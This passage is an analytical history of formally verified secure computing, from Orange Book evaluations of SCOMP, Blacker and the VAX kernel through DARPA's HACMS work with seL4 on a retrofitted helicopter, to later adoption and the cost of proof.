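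Both sides can point to real failures. A design proof would miss a flaw like the overflow in binary search, and a code proof against the Bell–LaPadula rules would miss a leak through a file lock. Neumann's case is persuasive if designers use the proof as a tool. But the Orange Book used proofs to certify finished products, and Boyer and Moore's objection is hard to answer in that setting because the buyer of an A1 machine would run the code.

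### SCOMP, Blacker and the VAX kernel

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, began as the part of the Guardian project that would have connected users' terminals to Multics. In 1985 it became the first system to receive an A1 rating. The design proof was laborious because the tools were slow and could not completely process a complex specification, so engineers had to analyse many parts by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even.

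When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how many more customers an A1 rating would attract than a B3 rating. They said A1 might enlarge the market by 5 per cent at best, and Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. Because the two classes offered the same features, this is close to a direct estimate of customer demand for proof.

In 1984 the System Development Corporation began to develop Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network, with Defense Department money. The company had learned from Autodin II, where the programmers finished before the mathematicians. This time it taught the programmers the formal notation and made the mathematicians check the design documents and later the code. They found many problems early by reading them. They still had to write and prove each specification an average of about three times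 before they got the level of detail right.

Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Its proof covered the rules on classified information but left out the encryption functions. The developers considered a security policy that covered both, but decided it was more than A1 required and beyond the state of the art. Blacker's users also depended on encryption to keep their traffic secret, so the highest available rating certified only part of their protection.

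In 1981 DEC conceived the VAX security kernel, a virtual machine monitor, which is a program that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. A research prototype was running by 1984. The team kept its development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network, to keep anyone from planting a flaw in it. Full testing at customers' sites began in late 1989 and went well. The developers were confident of an A1 rating, although they never finished the formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long.

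Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990. By then, the computers it ran on were slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers had also moved from time-sharing to individual workstations, and export controls would probably have blocked some foreign sales. DEC had plans to fix the technical problems, but Lipner did not believe sales would ever repay the cost. Some of the developers thought there were enough potential users, but DEC never put the kernel on sale, so nobody can now tell who was right.

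### Seventy-six evaluations

Lipner's table of evaluations from 1984 to 1998 shows how far the results fell short of the plan. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* describes the situation in October 1990. It is a chapter of the 1991 review that also contains both National Research Council chapters.

| Class | Ratings by October 1990 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
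| C1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 13 | 32 |
| B1 | 3 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 76 |

Only 4 of the 76 evaluations were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1. The evaluations covered fewer than 76 distinct products because manufacturers submitted new versions of the same system. According to Lipner, nobody started a new system aimed at B2 or above after the centre shifted its attention to C2 in the late 1980s. The high ratings of the 1990s went to projects already under way, such as Blacker, and to new versions of older systems.

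Evaluation was unpredictable even at the lower classes. The 1982 draft had listed RACF, IBM's access-control package, as a likely C2, but RACF received a C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to how it treated deleted files. A C2 system had to guarantee that a new file contained no remnants of old ones, and IBM's engineers thought checking for this would slow the machine too much. A competing package that included the check received a C2.

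Other disputes were about wording. A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", and manufacturers and evaluators disagreed about whether a communication channel between two running programs was one. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, although the Orange Book required little documentation for them. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers did not use.

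By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year. Many of its evaluators had little experience of building or analysing complex systems. One staff member told the National Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." Ratings often arrived after the manufacturer had replaced the product.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the outcome as a vicious circle. Secure systems took years to build and evaluate, so they were expensive and already out of date when they went on sale. Buyers chose ordinary products instead. The manufacturer then had to recover its costs from fewer sales, which raised the price of each machine and put off more buyers. If Honeywell had paid for a code proof of SCOMP's kernel, at 7 to 20 person-years, the proof would have added between a fifth and two-thirds of a year's skilled labour to each machine if spread over 30 machines, but less than two days if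 spread over 3,000.

Government buyers did little to break the circle. The National Academies' committee looked at 30 requests for proposals that federal agencies issued in 1989, ten of them from defence organisations. Five of the 30 stated no security requirement. Five of the defence requests cited official security standards, but three named no Orange Book class. Agencies that nominally needed rated products tended to buy whatever was available and worked with their existing machines. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that complied. The sample was small, but manufacturers also told both the committee and MacKenzie and Pottinger that strong requirements were often weakened before anyone signed a contract.

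The Military Airlift Command, whose request had helped to start the effort, was among the buyers that did not wait for an evaluation. In 1990, twenty years after the command asked for a multilevel system, the Air Force adopted a multilevel database from the company Sybase for the command's worldwide aircraft-tracking system. Sybase had spent five years building the database to B1 requirements, but the centre had not yet finished its criteria for databases. The committee expected the Air Force to use the database for a full year, without independent assurance, before the centre released any evaluation of it.

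### "C2 by '92" and the Common Criteria

In July 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies and their contractors to meet class C2 within five years on multiuser computers that held classified or sensitive information. The slogan was "C2 by '92". C2 required logins, access controls and audit records, but not a formal model or proof.

The number of evaluations rose, but it peaked after the deadline, with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly avoid buying one that had been through a C2 evaluation. But the rating could mean little in practice. According to the National Research Council, no computer's rating covered its network software as of 1991, so connecting a rated computer to a network formally voided the rating. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection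 and with their floppy drives disabled.

Europeans blamed some of the trouble on how the Orange Book tied features to assurance. A product could reach A1 only if it had every feature of B3, so a simple device with an excellent proof had no suitable class. The requirement also made proof harder, because more features mean more code. MITRE's demonstration kernel of the 1970s had about 1,000 instructions, SCOMP's had ten times as many lines, and the VAX kernel was larger still. A specialist verifying 2 to 6 lines a day would need between eight months and two years to verify 1,000 lines.

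Schaefer attributes the loss of simplicity partly to a change in terminology. Designers kept finding programs, such as schedulers, that could leak information but did not fit comfortably inside a small kernel. They replaced the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base", which was vaguer and, in his account, no longer implied that the design had to be conceptually simple. At B3, the Orange Book again required the base to be small enough to analyse, but it set no limit on size.

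France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published draft criteria in 1990 that graded features on one scale and confidence that they worked correctly on another, from E0 to E6. Walker opposed separating the two. He argued that a programme manager could use a single class without understanding what went into it, and that people who picked their own combinations would "get hurt real bad". The National Research Council's committee recommended partial separation. It also worried about unsuitable combinations, but it thought single ratings misled inexperienced buyers into believing they could solve a complex security problem by choosing a product with the right label.

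The international Common Criteria, which replaced both schemes at the end of the 1990s, mostly followed the European approach. It allowed for proofs of small, simple products, but early evaluations required as much documentation as before. Around the same time, independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, which showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the US branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and replaced them with tests of specific features.

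### The market and the research

Lipner finds it hard to call the Orange Book anything but a failure if its aim was a rich supply of high-assurance systems. By 2014 the only such system still on sale was a descendant of SCOMP. He thinks the case for success is stronger if the aim was to make manufacturers take security seriously, since the features that C2 required are now common. Overall, he concludes that the scheme did more harm than good because it drew researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of mandatory security. He is unusually well informed but hardly detached, since he sat on the Anderson panel, reviewed the Orange Book and cancelled the VAX kernel.

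The evidence on ordinary security is mixed. In 1980 most commercial systems had no security features, and by 1990 a significant number did. Many specialists told the National Academies' committee that government policy deserved the credit. But companies had begun selling access-control packages for IBM mainframes in the 1970s, before the Orange Book existed, because more people were sharing those machines. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the same features anyway. Even if the scheme deserves full credit for these features, they give premise 2 little support, because a C2 system needed no formal methods.

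The failure at A1 was largely commercial. SCOMP earned its rating but lost money, and DEC cancelled the VAX kernel after a successful field test. Blacker also took years and served a narrow purpose, but its sponsor wanted it and was paying for it, and its developers finished. With its STU-III secure telephone, the NSA had shown what a committed buyer could do. It involved several manufacturers in the design, and the Defense Department bought several thousand of the phones in 1990, many to lend to contractors. The price of a secure line fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000 per unit. The comparison is loose, because encrypted telephones are much easier to sell than a new operating system, but it suggests that Walker expected too much of commercial customers. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about leaks, and few firms had any use for the military's classification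 levels.

The research also had shortcomings that more customers would not have fixed. The Naval Research Laboratory tested a military e-mail system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable, and Lipner thinks such results probably helped turn the centre towards C2. A1 proofs still did not directly cover the running code, and Blacker's did not cover its encryption. But the poor record of evaluated products under attack is weak evidence against proof, since 61 of the 76 Orange Book evaluations were at B1 or below, where nobody had proved anything.

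Some of the engineering remained useful after the products were gone. In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) returned to the cancelled VAX kernel 22 years later for guidance on how to divide such a system into layers, keep it small and verify it. Class A2 would have required a proof of the code itself. Heiser and Elphinstone identify seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation, which its developers announced in 2009, some 26 years after the Orange Book deferred that requirement.

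## HACMS and the verified helicopter

A verified kernel only provides protection once someone builds a system on it. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from August 2012 to the spring of 2017, built systems on seL4 and so provides a second test of premise 2. Its best-known result was a Boeing helicopter that kept flying while attackers controlled part of its software.

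Security needs had changed since the Orange Book because vehicles now had radio links and software controlled their brakes and steering. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2011, researchers led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage replaced all the software in an ordinary car without touching it. One of their four methods was a doctored song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player. An attacker who did the same to a military drone could crash it without learning any secrets. HACMS therefore concentrated on integrity, which the research of the 1970s had neglected. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties". This definition demands more than class A1 did because it covers the running software as well as the design.

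### Teams and phases

The avionics company Rockwell Collins held the contract for the air team. Its partners were Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota, and Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that had built and verified seL4 before the programme began. According to the group's project page, *SMACCM*, the air team's work cost $18 million over four and a half years. A ground team worked on an army robot and a heavy transport truck. Draper Laboratory led the red team, in which the company Assured Information Security attacked the vehicles and Oxford University developed tools for finding flaws mathematically.

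Each team had one vehicle that every researcher could study and one that only people connected with it could work on. The air team had a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Researchers tried their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. This tested whether people could use methods they had not invented, which had been a serious problem on Autodin II.

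The programme had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the researchers had to give working vehicles to the red team, which checked whether the vehicles still worked as intended and whether they resisted attack.

### The helicopter before the retrofit

The Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. In the original design, the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ as a single application on Linux, and nothing inside the application stopped an intruder from moving from one function to another.

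Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into this version within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in other companies' components. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked. DARPA's online case study *HACMS* says Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could get in. The red team also connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

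### How a partition contains an attacker

seL4 does the job that the Anderson panel gave to a reference monitor. A program running on it can use a piece of memory or a device only by presenting a capability, which is a reference to the object together with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself. If the camera software has no capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys, it has no way to read them.

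Designers can therefore divide a system into separate partitions and decide which may communicate. On the quadcopter, the camera software ran inside Linux in one partition. A cryptography component in another partition checked every command from the ground, and only that component had a channel to the driver for the flight computer.

Suppose an attacker controls everything in the camera's partition and wants to turn the aircraft. The command to turn has to pass through the cryptography component, which forwards only messages with valid authentication. Forging such a message requires the key, which is in the cryptography component's memory, and the camera's channel to that component carries messages but gives no access to that memory. The attacker can destroy the camera software or send false information about what the camera sees, but cannot steer the aircraft.

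This argument holds however many flaws Linux has, as long as the kernel enforces the partitions, the cryptography component works, and nobody can guess the key. The cryptography component resembles the trusted subjects that complicated the Bell–LaPadula designs, but here the designers needed only a few such programs.

### The retrofit

In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues compare the work on the helicopter to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. In the first phase, Boeing's engineers put seL4 underneath the old mission software, which kept running on Linux, now inside a virtual machine. This did not improve security, because an intruder could still reach everything in that one virtual machine. The change also required a new processor board, since the old one lacked the virtualisation features seL4 needed.

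The engineers could then divide the software into separate parts. In Klein and colleagues' simplified version, communication with the ground went into one virtual machine, camera-based navigation into another, and the shared network connection into its own component. Finer divisions confine an intruder more tightly but take more engineering work and slow communication between the parts.

Next, the engineers replaced critical parts with components written in Ivory, a language from Galois that generates C code. These ran directly on seL4, without Linux. An Ivory program cannot read past the end of an array or follow a null pointer, and the compiler adds checks for arithmetic overflow, the fault in the binary search. In the second phase, the team rewrote part of the mission software this way and added components to authenticate orders and decide which ground station could give them.

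The third phase extended the work to the flight computer, whose software had grown from 20,000 to about 40,000 lines when Boeing moved it to VxWorks, a commercial operating system. The team rewrote the outer control loops and the input and output code in Ivory. It also added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The finished helicopter was a mixture of old and new software:

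| Part | Treatment | Main reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 added underneath | proofs, incomplete for this processor |
| Authentication and ground-station permissions | written in Ivory | memory safety, and proofs about the design |
| Camera software | left on Linux | none, so a partition confines it |
| Outer flight-control loops | rewritten in Ivory | memory safety |
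| VxWorks on the flight computer | kept | contact with the outside only through the mission computer |

The helicopter flew with the second-phase software on 24 July 2015, 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling. Speed had been a weakness of the security kernels of the 1970s. seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, the operation that matters most, which is about 10 per cent more than the 206 taken by an unverified kernel that Fisher and colleagues use for comparison.

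### What the team proved

The main theorem about seL4 is its code proof, which passes through several levels of detail. Call the abstract specification A, the more detailed design specification D, the C code C and the binary instructions B, and write beh(X) for everything that X can do. On the ARMv7 processor architecture, the proofs establish

beh(B) ⊆ beh(C) ⊆ beh(D) ⊆ beh(A).

If the specification allows no behavior in which a component changes data without permission, the implementation has no such behavior either. The developers could therefore prove this integrity property for the specification and know that it also held for the instructions that the processor runs.

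A second theorem, authority confinement, shows that no component can gain more rights than the policy allows. A third, on confidentiality, uses a form of noninterference that permits any flow of information the policy explicitly allows, which avoids the old difficulty with encryption devices.

The air team also proved properties of whole vehicles. By the end of the first phase, it had shown that the quadcopter's software was memory-safe, that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that its motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The last property does not guarantee that messages arrive, because an enemy can jam the radio.

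The team used a tool called AGREE for the helicopter. Engineers give each component a contract listing what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return, and the tool tries to prove that the contracts together imply a property of the whole system. The helicopter follows a NATO protocol with five levels of authority, in which a ground station needs level 3 to operate the camera and level 4 to navigate. Rockwell Collins's *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) lists one of the guarantees, that if the input component receives a navigation command, the current level is 4.

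This proof is about a model of the design, so engineers still have to show that each component fulfils its contract, which they may do by testing. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the tools did not provide an overall proof of the system's security.

### What the proofs took for granted

The largest gap concerned the helicopter's processor. seL4's full set of proofs applied to ARMv7, but the Little Bird's new mission computer had an Intel Core i7. About half the kernel's code differed between the ARM and Intel versions. During the project, the Australian group proved that the kernel's design specification for 64-bit Intel processors matched its abstract specification. In September 2017, seven months after the helicopter's final demonstration, the proof connecting that design to the C code still relied on unproved assumptions.

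In Orange Book terms, the Intel kernel had a design proof but no finished code proof. DARPA's case study nevertheless says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. That claim was too strong for the helicopter, although nobody has shown that the unproved part contained a flaw. The quadcopter had an ARM processor, and the team completed a code proof for the version of seL4 that uses ARM's virtualisation features. But the security theorems and the proof about binary instructions still applied only to the version without those features.

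HACMS assumed throughout that hardware worked correctly. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can stop attached devices from overwriting the kernel's memory, but the team included it only in the Intel kernel's specification, not in the proof.

Timing also matters because flight software must meet deadlines, so the team calculated the longest time the kernel could keep a program waiting. It was one millisecond on an older ARM processor running at 572 MHz, in a system that performs no long kernel operations after it starts. ARM had stopped publishing the details needed to repeat the calculation for newer processors, so Rockwell Collins warns that the limit may not hold for those in the project.

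The kernel also enforces whatever permissions it receives, including wrong ones. A running system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could open a partition without violating any theorem about seL4. The Australian group's component system, CAmkES, generates the permissions from a description of the partitions, along with a proof that the permissions match the description. Another program sets up the permissions at startup, but the group had proved only a model of that program correct. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

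### The red-team trials

The red team had the source code and all the design documents. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also attended design meetings. Physical access and hardware attacks were not allowed. The programme managers focused on remote attacks because an enemy could use them against many vehicles at once.

| Trial | Starting position | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
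| Original vehicles, early in the programme | remote attacker with source code | six weeks | red team took control of both aircraft |
| Quadcopter, end of phase 1 | the same | six weeks | no break-in |
| Both aircraft, end of phase 2 | the same, then full control of the camera's Linux partition | six weeks | no remote break-in, and no escape from the partition |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | malware in the camera software and on a USB device | one flight | some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |
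| Quadcopter at DEF CON, August 2021 | open invitation to hackers | one convention | no takeover |

The second-phase trial was the most demanding. The researchers gave the attackers administrator rights in the camera's partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and let them run any code they wanted. In one test they attacked from that partition while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed for flight kept working.

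The helicopter's 2017 flight simulated two ways for an enemy to get malicious software aboard. In the first, a device plugged in during maintenance tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. In the second, camera software that a supplier had supposedly tampered with tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack spread.

DARPA writes that two test pilots were on board and that the team was "willing to risk the lives of those two pilots". Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. Either way, the risk was smaller than DARPA suggests. According to Rockwell Collins, the safety pilot could disable the autonomous system and fly by hand, which kept the flight safe whatever happened to the mission software. The flight shows that the partitions worked in a real aircraft, but the safety of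 those on board did not depend on the proofs alone.

DARPA let anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, try to hack the quadcopter. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* quotes Darren Cofer, who had worked on the air team, saying attackers could do "anything" in the camera software without affecting the ground station's control. DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, for safety. The event adds little to the evidence from the earlier trials, since a casual visitor is much less likely to find a subtle flaw than a paid team with six weeks and the design documents.

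### The cost of seL4's proof

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, roughly the length of SCOMP's kernel. Its developers estimate that designing and writing it took 2 person-years, and proving it correct took 11. They spent 9 more on improving their proof tools. With 250 working days in a year, as in the estimates for the 1980s, the rates are:

| Work counted | Person-years | Lines of C per person-day |
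|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 11 | 3.6 |
| Proof and tools | 20 | 2.0 |
| Proof, tools, design and coding | 22 | 1.8 |

The 1987 estimate was 2 to 6 lines a day, so by this measure verification had become no faster in more than twenty years. The comparison is rough because the older figure came from a communications program of about 4,000 lines, and the parts of a kernel are unusually hard to verify separately. CertiKOS, a smaller research kernel in Fisher and colleagues' survey, had 2,000 lines and took one person-year, or 8 lines a day.

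The depth of the proof had changed much more than the speed. seL4's proof of correctness is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines of proof for every line of C, and a computer checks all of it. SCOMP's engineers had proved only a design, partly by hand.

Part of the improvement came from faster computers and better algorithms. Many questions about software reduce to whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a very long logical formula. In a test on identical hardware, the best program of 2002 for this task took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. That is a factor of 25, though Fisher and colleagues call it two orders of magnitude. Researchers could also use mature proof tools, whereas earlier teams often had to invent their own.

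The developers had also learned to write the program and the proof together. On Autodin II, the mathematicians had worked backwards from finished code. A programmer who knows the code will be verified can choose the version that is easier to prove correct.

Verifying only a small part mattered at least as much. By the end of the programme, the helicopter's two computers had about 127,000 lines of application code, counting the original mission software and the enlarged flight software. Verifying that much code at seL4's rate would take about 140 person-years, excluding Linux and VxWorks. The team instead relied on an already verified kernel and used less laborious methods for the rest. The same kernel could serve a quadcopter, a helicopter and a truck, so its cost could be shared across products, unlike SCOMP's.

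### How far "unhackable" is true

Air Force Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable", and DARPA maintains that nobody has yet hacked the system. But according to the red team's report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final vehicles had "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", though vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme.

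Some of the flaws were errors in specifications. The red team got one of the air vehicles to violate its geofence, and found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the designers had modelled its braking badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and the designers assume that it can slow by 5 metres per second every second. Under that assumption it stops in 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so they can prove that it will stop 2 metres short of a wall if it starts to brake 12 metres away. If the real brakes are half as strong, the vehicle needs 20 metres and hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 12), or about 6.3 metres per second, even though the software does exactly what the designers proved it would do.

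Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope early on. Draper Laboratory also found that people who were not experts in the tools could misunderstand the tools' guarantees and so build an insecure system they believed was protected. This matters because the method's great attraction was that ordinary engineers could use it.

These findings are compatible with Cofer and colleagues' statement that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, if "vulnerabilities" means faults in the software rather than in its requirements. Cofer and colleagues also quote the red team's final assessment that the verified components had no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation, which is an impressive result but a much narrower claim than "unhackable".

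The Anderson panel warned in 1972 that a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown. The HACMS trials were more informative than that, because the red team had already broken into the original helicopter within an hour, so incompetence doesn't easily explain its later failure over six weeks. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the chance of an exploitable flaw was 50 per cent before the trial. If the team would have found such a flaw four times out of five, its failure lowers the chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If it would have found the flaw only one time in five, the chance falls only to 44 per cent. Giving the attackers the source code and a foothold inside the aircraft made their failure better evidence.

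Failed attacks, however many, don't show that the aircraft could withstand methods the rules prohibited. A real enemy could jam the radio, tamper with a processor or steal an operator's credentials. Stolen credentials would be especially damaging because the designers required the aircraft to obey any order from an authorised user, including an order to crash. They reasoned that it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate operator might need to do.

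HACMS's defenders are mostly candid about such limits. Fisher and colleagues write that formal methods "are not a magic wand" and that the results apply only if the assumptions hold. Klein and colleagues restrict their approach to security properties that partitioning the software can enforce, with help from a few small trusted components. For example, a partition can keep the camera from steering the helicopter but cannot ensure the navigation software chooses a sensible route. Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns if a property depends on too many trusted components, or on large ones.

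HACMS supports premise 2 much better than the Orange Book did, because Boeing's own engineers made an existing aircraft far harder to attack without making it worse to fly. But the premise requires systems that met a mission need, and the Little Bird was a research aircraft. In the last phase, the researchers studied how to use the technology in ground robots, military trucks, satellites, networked weapons and ship control systems. They reported on what might be useful in every study, and in some they also demonstrated the technology on part of the system.

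## Adoption after HACMS and the falling cost of proof

Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the success of HACMS led to a clause in the John McCain defence authorisation act directing the Defense Department to study the programme's methods. But putting those methods into weapons is much harder than studying them, and DARPA uses the word "transition" both for tools the armed forces are still developing and for tools in operation.

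### What went into service

In its HACMS case study, DARPA writes that the programme's tools have passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies, but it names no vehicle or weapon in service that runs them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists three commercial products: a tool for building virtualised systems, an operating system for connected devices, and a voice system that air-traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. It lists both HACMS aircraft under "tech demo".

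Such lists probably understate defence use. The foundation notes that many products are not public or cannot be, and Trustworthy Systems reports that systems built on seL4 have handled classified military information. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a talk by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its ten years of work with the kernel, including real deployments. Trustworthy Systems also says more than two billion phones ran OKL4, an earlier relative of seL4. Because seL4's proofs do not apply to OKL4, those phones are evidence of demand for small kernels but not for proof.

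The table sorts some of the better-documented cases by how far they have got.

| System | Contribution of formal methods | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voice system for air-traffic and maritime controllers | seL4 keeps its functions apart | commercial product |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives | DARPA's tools for software security | in use |
| Unnamed system from the company DornerWorks | verified Ethernet driver | deployed |
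| Air Force satellite software platform | operating system built on seL4 | tools for adoption in development |
| Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot | seL4 under the control software | demonstration |
| Army ground robots | robot software on seL4 | proofs of concept |
| Polaris MRZR military vehicle | DARPA's patching tools | test in 2024 |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | retrofit with DARPA's tools | project announced in June 2025 |

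Most of the military entries are pilots. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, describe the joint successes of DARPA and the Army as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". All three work with DARPA and want the Army to use formal methods more, so they had no reason to understate these successes.

One project comes close to what the Military Airlift Command requested in 1970. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, describes work at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, on mission computers for small unmanned aircraft that handle several levels of classified data. He calls the technology deployable, which does not mean it has been deployed.

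On the public evidence, premise 2 is true of a few systems, mostly civilian, and perhaps of some classified ones. It is still a forecast for weapons and vehicles.

### What DARPA tried to fix

HACMS mostly retrofitted existing vehicles. Aerospace engineers had few tools for finding security weaknesses in a design, so they often found them in late testing or after delivery, when repairs cost most. DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE) paid for tools for analysing designs before construction. The Collins team from HACMS also led work on CASE. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, the results included a framework for verified initialisation, which HACMS had only partly achieved.

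Specialists remained scarce. The National Academies found that most of the people who built the best-known verified systems had a doctorate in a related field or were earning one. It also found that students can almost always get a computer science degree without learning formal methods. DARPA concedes that formal methods tools are less polished than ordinary ones and take a long time to learn. Its PROVERS programme aims to make them usable by ordinary engineers. In the Collins project under PROVERS, engineers model a system and write contracts for its components, and a tool generates C or Rust code to run on seL4.

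PROVERS also helped develop CN further, a verification tool for C from the University of Cambridge. The company Galois used CN on the DornerWorks Ethernet driver in the table. Galois had little time or money, so it verified the existing driver instead of writing a new one. Its engineers had to work out the device's behaviour from a datasheet, and they replaced seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. The result is useful, but the proof depends on both approximations.

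Old code is also difficult to verify because it was not written with proof in mind. V-SPELLS, another DARPA programme, develops tools to modernise large legacy programs. Assured Micropatching deals with programs whose source code is no longer available. It supplied the tools for the MRZR test. According to Mills and colleagues, attackers who got into the vehicle during that test could not make it do anything its operator had not approved.

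New code is also hard to keep verified because it keeps changing. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Byron Cook of Amazon explains that renaming a variable from x to y can prevent an automatic prover from ever finishing a check that used to take three seconds. Engineers then have to repair the proof even though nothing important in the program has changed. PROVERS also aims to reduce this work.

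The last step is to get the tools into live military programmes. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months each on operational platforms, which will measure the resilience gained and the cost, time and expertise needed. DARPA hopes they will also shorten the military's process for authorising new software. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper as a Capstone platform. MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DoD Cybersecurity* adds that a red team will test the drone after the retrofit. If the project keeps to schedule, it should finish around mid-2027.

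Capstone projects are a better test of demand than HACMS because they are jointly funded, and a service that spends its own money on a retrofit gives some evidence that it wants one. At a 2025 colloquium to promote the effort, DARPA's deputy director declared, "Today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" (Military Embedded Systems). Kathleen Fisher said at the same event that defence companies had the tools they needed but were well behind in adopting them (Breaking Defense, 2025).

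### Why Amazon paid

Some commercial firms paid for formal verification despite the same obstacles. In early 2024 Amazon's cloud business replaced the program that decides whether a request may reach a customer's files or computers, which runs more than a billion times a second. According to the National Academies, the engineers wrote and verified the new version in Dafny, a language with built-in support for proof, and translated it into Java that their colleagues could read.

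The new program is three times as fast as the old one. If a decision used to take 30 microseconds of processor time and now takes 10 (both figures are invented), saving 20 microseconds a billion times a second would free about 20,000 processors. Amazon could justify a lot of proof work by those savings alone, without counting any benefit to security.

Advocates of formal methods had argued for decades that proof was the best way to get enough assurance. Most companies remained unconvinced because nobody could weigh the extra assurance against the extra cost. Amazon's team argued instead that the program had to be trustworthy in any case, and that proof would let them change it faster than review and testing would. Microsoft had a similar experience when it put verified parsers, which interpret incoming data, into the component that routes network traffic between virtual machines. Performance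 improved there too.

Safety has also been enough reason to adopt formal methods. Britain's air traffic controllers have used iFACTS, a partly automated planning system with 250,000 lines of verified code, since 2011. iFACTS is unusually large. Most of the other successes that the National Academies discuss are small programs that very many people depend on, so the cost of each proof is spread across many people.

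Amazon benefits directly from verifying its software because it both writes and runs it, and loses customers if it fails. In a weapons programme, the contractor would do the extra work of verification while the armed service got most of the benefit, so the contractor has little reason to do it unless the contract pays for it. Even at Amazon, specialists are a large expense. Cook estimates that the team that verified a new hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, had roughly one formal-methods expert for every engineer.

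Many companies have chosen a guarantee that is weaker than full verification but costs less. Languages such as Rust rule out most memory errors without requiring programmers to write proofs. As Google's Android developers moved to such languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent in six years. These languages compete with full verification for the same budgets, although they cannot show that a program does what it is meant to do.

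### What AI has done to the cost

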